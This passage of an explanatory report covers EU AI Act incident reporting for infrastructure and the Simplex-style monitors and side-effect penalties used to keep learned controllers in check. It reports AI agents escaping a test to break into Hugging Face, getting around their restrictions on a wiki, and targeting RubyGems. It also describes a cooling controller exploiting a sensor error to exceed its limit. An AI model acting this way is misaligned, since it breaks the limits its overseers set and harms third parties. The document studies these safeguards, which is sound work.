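The Act requires reports only at the third level. The Commission says it tries to align its reporting system with the OECD's, but the phrase was in the Commission's first proposal for the Act in April 2021, before the OECD wrote its definitions. The OECD therefore probably took it from the EU.

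The 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to the listed harms. Legislators dropped these near misses from the final Act but kept the requirement of irreversibility, so the definition excludes most failures that operators manage to fix.

### What the Commission counts as irreversible

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission consultation announcement, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

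Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens life, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Almost any large power cut would qualify. To decide whether the disruption is also irreversible, the European Commission lists five things to consider:

- It requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available.
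- It contaminates water, soil or air.
- It destroys or corrupts essential records that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct.
- It permanently disables a critical point in a network, such as a substation or rail junction, that would take years to repair or replace.
- It destroys a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

If the provider still doesn't know after two days whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report anyway. This is sensible, since engineers may need a week to find out whether a flooded transformer still works.

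The list sets different thresholds for different kinds of damage. A substation has to be out of action for years, but contamination has no minimum duration or amount, so a literal reading would include ammonia that blows away within an hour. Damage to a compressor with a four-month delivery time might count, because the compressor may be "specialised equipment" that is "not readily available". Neither the Commission nor the US military's severity table gives a general rule for how long recovery can take before damage counts as irreversible.

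The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted it.

### When the duty takes effect

Article 73 was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

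The Commission's original Omnibus proposal delayed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the proposal did not change its date. But until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, and providers have nothing to report under Article 73. If the final law kept the proposal's structure, the two-day duty is in force but will have no effect on infrastructure software until December 2027.

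### Three failures under the draft

To judge the test, suppose an AI system helps to run a regional power grid and the full duty applies.

Suppose an AI system disconnects too many generators and a region loses power. Operators restore all supplies within a day, as they did after the Iberian blackout of 2025. The disruption is serious, but nobody has to rebuild anything and no records are lost, so it is not irreversible and the two-day reporting deadline doesn't apply.

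The provider may still have to report the harm to people. If somebody dies because an oxygen machine stops, the AI system has indirectly led to a death, and the provider has ten days to report it. If somebody goes to hospital with hypothermia, the provider has 15 days. The Texas outage of 2021 would probably have been reportable on these grounds if an AI system had caused it. Deaths in such cases don't count towards irreversibility, because the Commission's list bases that mostly on what happened to equipment, records and the environment, and a separate clause covers deaths.

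Suppose the system overloads a large transformer until its insulation fails. A replacement made to order could take years, so the disruption fits the draft's description of irreversible well. If the utility has a spare and installs it within a week, the equipment was readily available and the disruption is probably reversible. The same physical damage can therefore lead to different reporting duties, which makes sense for a rule about disruption. Even then, the provider might have to report serious harm to property within 15 days. Under the draft, such harm includes damage that leaves property unusable and exceeds 5% of its purchase price.

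Suppose an AI system corrupts a utility's control database by overwriting the settings for hundreds of relays, and the utility has a complete backup from the night before. The loss is reversible because the utility can restore the records, but staff have to confirm this within two days. If they have never tested the backup, the provider should send an initial report while they find out whether it works.

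Restoring the database could also destroy evidence. Article 73 forbids a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. The Commission's examples include changes to software, settings and log files. Restoring service is arguably not an investigation, but it is safer to copy the corrupted database before overwriting it. Restoring the backup does not undo anything the relays did while their settings were wrong.

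### The duty that utilities already have

European utilities report many of these failures under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which covers operators in energy, transport, water, health and other sectors. An operator must report an incident that has severely disrupted its services or is capable of doing so, whether or not the disruption can be reversed. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

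| Failure | Irreversible under the AI Act draft? | Reportable under NIS2? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-long blackout | No | Yes |
| Destroyed transformer | Yes, unless a replacement is readily available | Yes, if it caused or could have caused severe disruption |
| Corrupted database with a good backup | No | Yes, if it could have caused severe disruption |

A companion directive on critical entities requires a similar notice within 24 hours, and it too covers incidents that could have caused significant disruption.

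These laws also narrow the AI Act's own reporting duty for some providers. Under Article 73(9), if another EU law already imposes an equivalent duty on the provider of an Annex III system, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In the draft, the European Commission applies this exemption to AI systems for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

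Oddly, this reading of the AI Act would require a report on a load-shedding program that repeatedly cuts off poorer districts first, an example the Commission itself gives, but not on one that destroys a substation. If the final guidance keeps this reading, the clause on irreversible disruption will hardly ever apply to the AI systems that control infrastructure.

Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission says that a disruption reported under NIS2 also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. The two passages seem to conflict. The wording of Article 73(9) supports a narrower exemption, because it refers to *providers* that are subject to other reporting laws, and NIS2 mostly binds operators. A small software company that sells a program to a utility may have no duty under NIS2, and on the narrower reading it would still have to report within two days.

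The difference matters because the reports go to different authorities. A utility's NIS2 report goes to the cybersecurity authorities and covers only that utility. The software company's report goes to an authority that supervises the product and can act on every copy sold in the country.

### Near misses and chains of failures

The strongest objection to the threshold is that it excludes failures that operators fix. Suppose operators can fix nine out of ten failures of a certain kind. On average, nine fixable failures will happen before the first irreversible one, and the provider need not report any of them unless someone is hurt or property is badly damaged. A rule limited to irreversible harm would not have covered the early warnings at T2 and on Field Hill.

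In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make a different complaint, that the draft assumes one system and one event, although failures can have several causes. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading programs reacted to one another and shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. They also warn that false data fed into connected AI systems on a power grid could cause a series of outages.

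The draft partly answers this, because it covers indirect causes. An AI system caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. But this test can fail when there are more causes than necessary. For example, three companies' controllers might each switch on 10 megawatts of heating when electricity becomes cheap, in an area where the transformer burns out if demand jumps by 20 megawatts or more. If all three switch on together, they destroy the transformer. Any two would have been enough to destroy it, so each company can argue that its controller was not the cause.

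The Commission might reply that its test concerns the harm "in its concrete form", and that 30 megawatts destroyed the transformer sooner than 20 would have. A clearer rule would require a report from every provider whose system contributed substantially to the harm.

A high threshold also has reasonable arguments behind it. The European Commission says the threshold filters out reports that authorities don't need to act on or know about. Its examples of ordinary incidents include misclassifications and temporary downtime, which happen constantly. An authority that received a report of each one might overlook the few that mattered. A two-day deadline also takes engineers away from repairs when they are most needed, which is a good reason to reserve it for the most serious cases.

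This is a better argument for limiting the short deadline to a few cases than for requiring no report in the others. NIS2 shows that authorities can ask for reports of events that might have caused severe disruption but didn't, at least from large operators with security staff. A small software company would find this harder. It could instead send a summary every few months of the failures it had recovered from, so that an authority could see whether the same fault kept returning.

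### The code for general-purpose models

The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude come under different rules. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, adds specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists them:

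- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code's safety chapter also uses reversibility to help companies recognise systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. Several features can contribute to such a risk, including speed, a tendency to cascade, and being difficult or impossible to reverse, but none is essential. A risk can therefore qualify even if people could undo the damage with great effort, whereas such damage might not meet the threshold in Article 3(49)(b). Signatories must assess some risks regardless, including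 large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so reversibility matters mainly for the risks they identify themselves.

Three of the Code's measures also refer to near misses, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a consultant's analysis (Hennis, 2026). For example, a company may have to reassess its whole safety framework after a near miss. But it doesn't have to report the near miss to the AI Office as a serious incident.

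### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, caused several incidents in 2026. None involved critical infrastructure in the sense of a power grid or water supply, but they were the first serious test of the reporting rules.

| Incident | What the agents did | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into a company that hosts AI models | Yes |
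| DseWiki, May to July | Used a German developers' wiki as their own notice board | Sources disagree |
| RubyGems, May | Targeted a public software registry | Not by mid-September |

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before making it public, as officials confirmed in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Anthropic did the same for three break-ins by its models.

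In the wiki episode, four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The agents stored results on the wiki, left hints for later agents and sometimes tried to get around their own restrictions. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming in September that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had not reported the wiki episode. Regnier doesn't specify in the quoted remarks which incident the report covered, which might explain the disagreement.

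Independent researchers also revealed the RubyGems incident, saying that agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in the registry. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the attack it clearly reported was the most serious.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

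Irreversibility is little help in assessing the Hugging Face attack, which did not permanently disable anything comparable to a substation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected. If the agents had copied private data, nobody could have made it secret again. But the Commission's list for infrastructure covers the loss or corruption of records and does not mention copying.

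Lawyers and analysts therefore look to the other clauses, and they disagree about whether these cover the attack. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the definition arguably does not cover it, because it caused no death, injury, infrastructure disruption, fundamental-rights infringement or serious property damage. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

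The case for requiring a report is weaker for the wiki incident. Hennis points out that nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages hardly counts as serious harm to property. He suggests that a company might report such an event anyway because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Another dispute is whether the Act applied at all, because it generally exempts testing before a product goes on sale, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree, and no court has decided. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports a warning from four members of the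 European Parliament that the current rules leave out research and testing, which the Commission denies. The exemption would be hard to defend if it covered an attack on a company that never agreed to take part in the test.

American states also set high thresholds. California requires a report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, under much the same definition. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell short of the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

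GovAI, a research organisation, also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report. Much of what engineers know about T2, Field Hill and Lauda Air comes from investigators who worked for neither the operator nor the manufacturer. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

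By October the AI Office wanted more information than the companies had volunteered. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had sent reports but that her staff had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, it doesn't start for incidents the company hasn't noticed.

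## Learned controllers for cooling plants and buildings

The EU's reporting rules apply only after an AI system has done harm. Engineers who put a learned controller, a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, in charge of a cooling plant have to prevent harm beforehand. They can add a separate monitor that takes control away before the plant reaches a state it can't recover from. They can also train the controller itself to avoid irreversible actions. Companies already use versions of the monitor, while researchers have tested the training method mostly in small computer games.

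### How a learned controller runs a plant

A large building's cooling plant pumps cold water to coils that cool the indoor air. The water comes back warm, and machines called chillers move its heat into a second loop of water, which releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. Conventional software uses fixed rules to set how many chillers run and the target temperature, or set-point, of each one.

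Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a replacement for those rules that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tried in real buildings. Reinforcement learning means that a program improves its choices by seeking a numerical reward, which in this case was lower energy use. Every five minutes the controller went through four steps:

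1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on.
2. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including set-points and the number of pumps, that obeyed 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do to energy use, and to 24 other quantities with limits, over the next 15 minutes.
4. It discarded the combinations that it predicted would break a limit and usually sent the plant the one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time it tried a promising combination that it was less sure about.

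The ten networks often disagreed, and the controller added one standard deviation of their predictions to the average as a safety margin. Suppose the supply water has to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the average prediction is 44 °F and the standard deviation is 0.6 °F, the total is 44.6 °F and the combination passes. If the average is 44.5 °F and the standard deviation is 0.8 °F, the total is 45.3 °F and the combination fails. If the true errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a combination that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six.

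The conventional rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the learned controller take over. Control went back to the rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable combination. Staff could also take control back whenever its choices worried them. An operator then had to flip the switch again to return control to the learned controller, much as a technician has to reset a boiler after a lockout.

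### What these controllers have saved

Google used a similar system in its own data centres first. From 2016 its software recommended settings to the operators, who complained that applying them took too much work. By August 2018 a new version was adjusting the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than before when this version started and about 30% better nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% from the earlier recommendations. Google had confined the new version to a narrower range of settings for safety, which may explain some of the difference.

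The 30% figure compares the plants with their own past, so other improvements may have contributed. Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test at two sites, alternating days between the learned controller and the conventional rules for three months at each, then comparing hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

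More recent results come mainly from vendors and simulations. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned controllers, announced tests in live data centres that cool AI chips with liquid. The chips' power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which causes a delay of three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller responds to the power draw instead, in under ten seconds. The company reports that this reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional control, and that the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled sites. These figures come from the vendor and measure temperature swings, not energy use.

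*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed simulation in which researchers can compare learned controllers for liquid cooling. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

### A monitor and a fallback controller

The switch back to conventional rules resembles the Simplex architecture, a control software design from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts: a complex, unverified controller that normally runs the plant, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that determines when to switch. Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance.

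*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the complex controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers such arrangements for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

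The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller, as Luo and colleagues did every day, without repeating the safety analysis of the monitor and fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

To know when to switch, the monitor needs the recoverable set. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the admissible states, meaning those that obey every safety limit, and let $x_B(t; x_0)$ be the state of the plant at time $t$ if fallback controller $B$ takes over in state $x_0$. The recoverable set is

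$$\mathcal{R}_B = \{x_0 \in \mathcal{A} : x_B(t; x_0) \in \mathcal{A} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

A state can be admissible without being recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. Which states are recoverable also depends on the fallback, because a car with better brakes could get closer to the wall and still stop.

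The monitor has to switch while the plant is still inside the set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method. The monitor calculates how far the plant could move between two checks at its fastest rate of change, and switches if the plant is within that distance of the edge.

Luo and colleagues' automatic switch, by contrast, acted after the controller had broken a limit. This protects the plant only if somebody has set the limit low enough to leave time for recovery. The conventional rules weren't a verified fallback either, since they sometimes broke the same limits, some of which turned out to be too tight.

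### How hot a server room can get

Suppose the computers in a room give off 1 megawatt (MW) of heat and have to stay at or below 40 °C. Without cooling, the room warms by 1.2 K per minute. It takes six minutes to detect the problem, hand over to the fallback controller and restart the chillers. The room warms by 7.2 K in that time, so the handover has to come by 32.8 °C. In general,

$$T_{\text{handover}} = T_{\text{limit}} - r\,\tau$$

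where $r$ is the rate of warming and $\tau$ is the time needed to detect and restart.

| Heat from computers | Warming without cooling | Time to detect and restart | Latest handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1.2 K/min | 6 min | 32.8 °C |
| 2 MW | 2.4 K/min | 6 min | 25.6 °C |
| 1 MW | 1.2 K/min | 12 min | 25.6 °C |
| 2 MW | 2.4 K/min | 3 min | 32.8 °C |

If the room normally runs at 27 °C, doubling the load puts it outside the recoverable set even while the cooling is working. If the cooling failed, the room would reach 40 °C about 35 seconds before the cooling came back. A better monitor would not help, because there is no safe moment left to switch. The operator has to run the room cooler, restart the chillers faster, store cold water or limit the computers to about 1.8 MW.

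These assumptions are optimistic. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder give a usual chiller restart time of 10 to 15 minutes, or four to five for newer models. They use a 32 °C limit for the air entering the computers and warn that the air can at first warm by 5 °C per minute or more. With that limit, the 1 MW room would need a handover by 24.8 °C.

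Restart times also depend on who measures them and what they count as the end of the restart. Trane (2024) advertises chillers that are back in full operation within two minutes of power returning. Engineered Systems' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what* describes a sequence in which the chillers reach full output after seven and a half minutes. The cold water then takes another minute to reach the room, and the room's restart time has to include that minute.

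A tank of cold water can keep a room cool while the chiller restarts, if the pumps and fans have backup power. Lin and colleagues calculate that a 400-kilowatt room with a 12-minute chiller restart needs about 4.9 cubic metres of stored water. At 800 kilowatts, the same room needs 14.4 cubic metres, almost three times as much.

The load can also change faster than the temperature. A room at 30 °C is inside the recoverable set at 1 MW, but outside it if a large computing job doubles the load within seconds, even though the cooling controller has made no error. The monitor should therefore assume the highest load the computers could reach. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* warns that water temperatures in dense, liquid-cooled data centres can rise within seconds of a power cut, which may leave no time for a handover. The last protection is then in the chips,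 which slow down when they get too hot.

### Saving energy uses up the margin

Phaidra says steadier temperatures allow warmer cooling water, which saves energy. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that raising a chiller's set-point saves about 3.5% of its power for each degree Celsius, but add that warmer rooms leave operators less time to react.

At 1 MW and a starting temperature of 27 °C, the example room takes almost 11 minutes to reach 40 °C, which leaves a time margin of nearly five minutes. Starting at 30 °C, the margin is a little over two minutes. Raising the chiller's set-point by the same three degrees saves roughly 10% of the chiller's power but halves the margin. A controller rewarded for saving energy will tend to drift towards the warmest temperature its limits allow, so engineers have to set those limits to leave enough time for recovery.

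They also have to check the plant often enough. Suppose the restart takes five and a half of the six minutes, leaving half a minute to detect the failure. If the monitor took readings only every five minutes, as the learned controllers do, a failure could go unnoticed for almost that long. Recovery might then take ten and a half minutes, and the handover would have to happen by 27.4 °C instead of 32.8 °C.

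Switching to the fallback too early costs little by comparison. If the cooling plant draws 250 kilowatts under conventional rules and the learned controller saves 10% of that, a whole day on the fallback wastes 600 kilowatt-hours, worth about €90 at 15 cents each. Luo and colleagues also found smaller savings in hot weather and at high load, which is when there is the least time to spare. The operator can therefore use a cautious threshold without losing much of the savings. In a chemical plant, by contrast, every unnecessary dump can ruin a whole batch.

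### Whether the fallback works

An operator can measure most of the numbers in the example. *Chip to chiller experimental cooling failure analysis of data centers* describes tests that deliberately cut the air cooling to a room of working computers at two temperature settings. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* uses a pump failure to estimate how much heat a room and its contents absorb per degree of warming. The example room absorbs about 50 megajoules per degree. The tests have to include high loads, or they will miss the danger, as Boeing's test at idle power did.

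A fallback also needs electricity. Hurricane Sandy cut the power to Lower Manhattan in October 2012, and the data-centre operator Zayo ran on generators for three days. When the generators began to have problems, staff shut down parts of the cooling to avoid losing the whole site, and the temperature soon ran out of control, according to ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what* (2013). In that situation the computers themselves have to be shut down, because a fallback controller that restarted the chillers would restore the load that staff were trying to shed.

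*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the monitor or the fallback also fails, there is no guarantee. Google's arrangement reduces this risk by running the learned controller in the cloud, while a separate local system checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. Engineers keep life-safety functions such as smoke control on hard-wired circuits for a similar reason.

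Researchers have changed the original design in two ways that matter for buildings. In the original, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the learned controller when it is safe to do so, and retrains it on what went wrong. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe, because a monitor checks the fallback's commands during operation. This could suit a cooling plant, since few building owners would pay for a mathematical proof that their existing control rules are safe. But checking commands before they are carried out requires an accurate model of the plant, which many buildings don't have.

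### Training an agent not to cause irreversible effects

A monitor protects only against dangers that someone has listed. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to write down every rule beforehand. Some AI researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty to discourage an agent (a program that chooses actions) from doing lasting damage that nobody thought to forbid.

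Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the agent's reward. It measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state for comparison, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

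Suppose a room's state depends only on whether each of three vases is whole or broken. There are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

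The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In one of the team's test games, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. In another game, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

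Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then following the consequences forward. They tested three baselines with three ways of measuring change. The simple return-to-start measure failed with every baseline, but relative reachability with the one-step baseline avoided all the bad behaviour they tested for. They don't claim to have found every way such a penalty could go wrong.

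### Beyond small games

The formula averages over every possible state, which is easy with three vases. But if each of the 50 measurements in Luo and colleagues' plant could take only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ states. Later methods avoid going through every state.

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game in which agents build or clear patterns that evolve by fixed rules and can easily wreck other patterns nearby. The penalty used just one extra goal, generated at random, and the agent still avoided many side effects while completing its tasks. One goal may be enough because an action that wrecks a large part of the surroundings usually affects many goals at once.

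Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a program to predict which of two moments in a recording came first. When the order is easy to learn, as with a glass that is always whole before it is broken, the change is probably irreversible. An agent then avoids actions that the program rates as hard to reverse. In one simple game, in which walking on grass ruins it, this eliminated the damage. The method also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

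These games are much more complex than the three-vase room, but they are still games. The more recent *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) has an agent practise changing chosen variables and penalises it for changing the others. This method doesn't need to calculate which states are reachable, so it should be easier to apply to a large system. However, it penalises changes whether or not they are reversible, and it compares the current state with the starting state, the same baseline that led the agent to take the customer's sushi. People and the weather change things in a building all day, so an agent trained this way could have a reason to work against the occupants.

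The one-step baseline is hard to apply in a cooling plant because somebody has to define "doing nothing". If it means switching the chillers off, the computer room overheats, and nearly any action looks harmless by comparison. Leaving the plant under its conventional control rules is a sensible baseline, but it depends on those rules being good. With that baseline, relative reachability would also not penalize damage that the rules would have caused anyway.

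### When the model is wrong

A side-effect penalty depends on what the agent has learned about the plant, and Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often ignored the control settings completely. The conventional rules had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the networks' predictions of energy use looked good on that data even when they relied only on the weather and other measurements. A penalty based on such a network would have rated every action as equally harmless.

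The team caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. They then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the conventional rules. Comparing the ten networks might not have revealed the error, because networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such shared faults as common in learned components.

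The outside safeguard needs a much simpler model, which for the example room includes only the rate of warming, the restart time and the temperature limit. Engineers can measure all three, and the learned controller's mistakes don't affect them. But the guarantee still depends on the accuracy of those numbers, as Hobbs and colleagues stress for models in general.

### Worn equipment and faulty sensors

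Luo and colleagues report that mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years, until somebody cleans it. A learned controller that retrains every day can adapt to the lost capacity, but a monitor that uses fixed numbers to describe the chiller can't.

Suppose the chillers in the 1 MW example could remove 1.2 MW when new and have since lost a fifth of that capacity. At full load, the room would now warm by about 3 K an hour even with every chiller running. The fallback could no longer hold the temperature, however early it took over, so the recoverable set at that load would be empty. The monitor would still contain the 32.8 °C figure calculated when the plant opened. Repeating the failure test every year at high load would reveal the problem.

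Faulty sensors can make both safeguards unreliable. In Luo and colleagues' trial, the 45 °F limit applied to the sensor on the main supply pipe, but the sensors inside the chillers sometimes read 2 °F higher. The learned controller found that it could save energy by setting the chillers to 47 °F while still meeting the limit. This was harmless if the main sensor was correct, but if that sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was actually at 47 °F and the controller was exploiting the error to exceed the limit.

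A monitor that used the same sensor would not have detected this. In the example room, a sensor that reads 2 K low would delay the handover until the room was actually at 34.8 °C, which leaves only four minutes and twenty seconds for a six-minute recovery. The monitor needs its own sensor and a threshold that allows for the likely error. It should also hand over when a reading is missing or frozen. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value, and their software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings. Filling gaps this way is reasonable for saving energy but dangerous in a monitor, because a room can warm by several degrees during the gap.

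### Damage that builds up slowly

A cooling plant can be damaged without coming near a temperature limit. Each time a chiller's compressor starts, its motor and moving parts are strained. No single start does noticeable harm, but starting and stopping too often, known as short-cycling, wears the compressor out early.

Luo and colleagues let each chiller turn on or off at most once every two hours. Because their networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, the researchers used separate rules instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run.

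Suppose a compressor lasts for 50,000 starts. At one start every two hours it would last more than 11 years, but at six starts an hour it would last about 11 months. A temperature monitor would not detect a problem in either case. To catch excessive wear, engineers have to include wear in the state, for example by counting starts and blocking any beyond a daily limit. They also need to keep the safeguard from adding to the wear. If the monitor switches to a backup controller at 32.8 °C and back at 32.7 °C, the two controllers could keep turning chillers on and off.

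A reachability penalty could in principle discourage short-cycling, since each start wears the compressor slightly and it cannot return to its earlier condition. But the effect of one start is tiny, and an agent that looks 15 minutes ahead would probably never learn it. The method that learns from the order of events could fail because its recordings show chillers both getting dirty and being cleaned. It would therefore class the dirt as reversible, which is correct only as long as technicians keep cleaning. The recordings might also contain no compressor failures for the method to learn from.

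Putting a price on wear may work better than either safeguard. If a new compressor costs €100,000 and lasts 50,000 starts, each start costs €2. At €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, an extra start is worthwhile only if it saves more than about 13 kilowatt-hours. Engineers can include the €2 cost of each start in the controller's reward. That cost leaves out any harm done while the building waits for a replacement compressor, so a firm limit on starts is still useful.

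It is harder to put a price on damage from damp. Cooling coils also dry the air, because water condenses on them when they are colder than the air's dew point. For air at 24 °C and 60% relative humidity, the dew point is about 16 °C. A controller that saves energy by running the water warmer will remove less moisture, and if the coil's surface rises above 16 °C it will remove none. Thermometers would still show comfortable temperatures while mould grew over several weeks in places such as behind a cupboard.

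One humid afternoon does no harm, so a limit on single readings would either trip constantly or miss the problem. It would be better to keep a running total of the hours above a chosen humidity, using a sensor near the coldest walls, where moisture collects first. The owner can replace mouldy plaster, but a tenant whose asthma gets worse may not fully recover.

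## Language-model agents that operate infrastructure through software

The learned controllers in the cooling-plant trials could only choose values for a dozen settings, whereas a language-model agent can write any command that its software accepts. Researchers are building such agents to repair cloud services, contain cyberattacks and manage databases. A common safety rule lets the agent take reversible actions on its own but requires a person's approval for irreversible ones.

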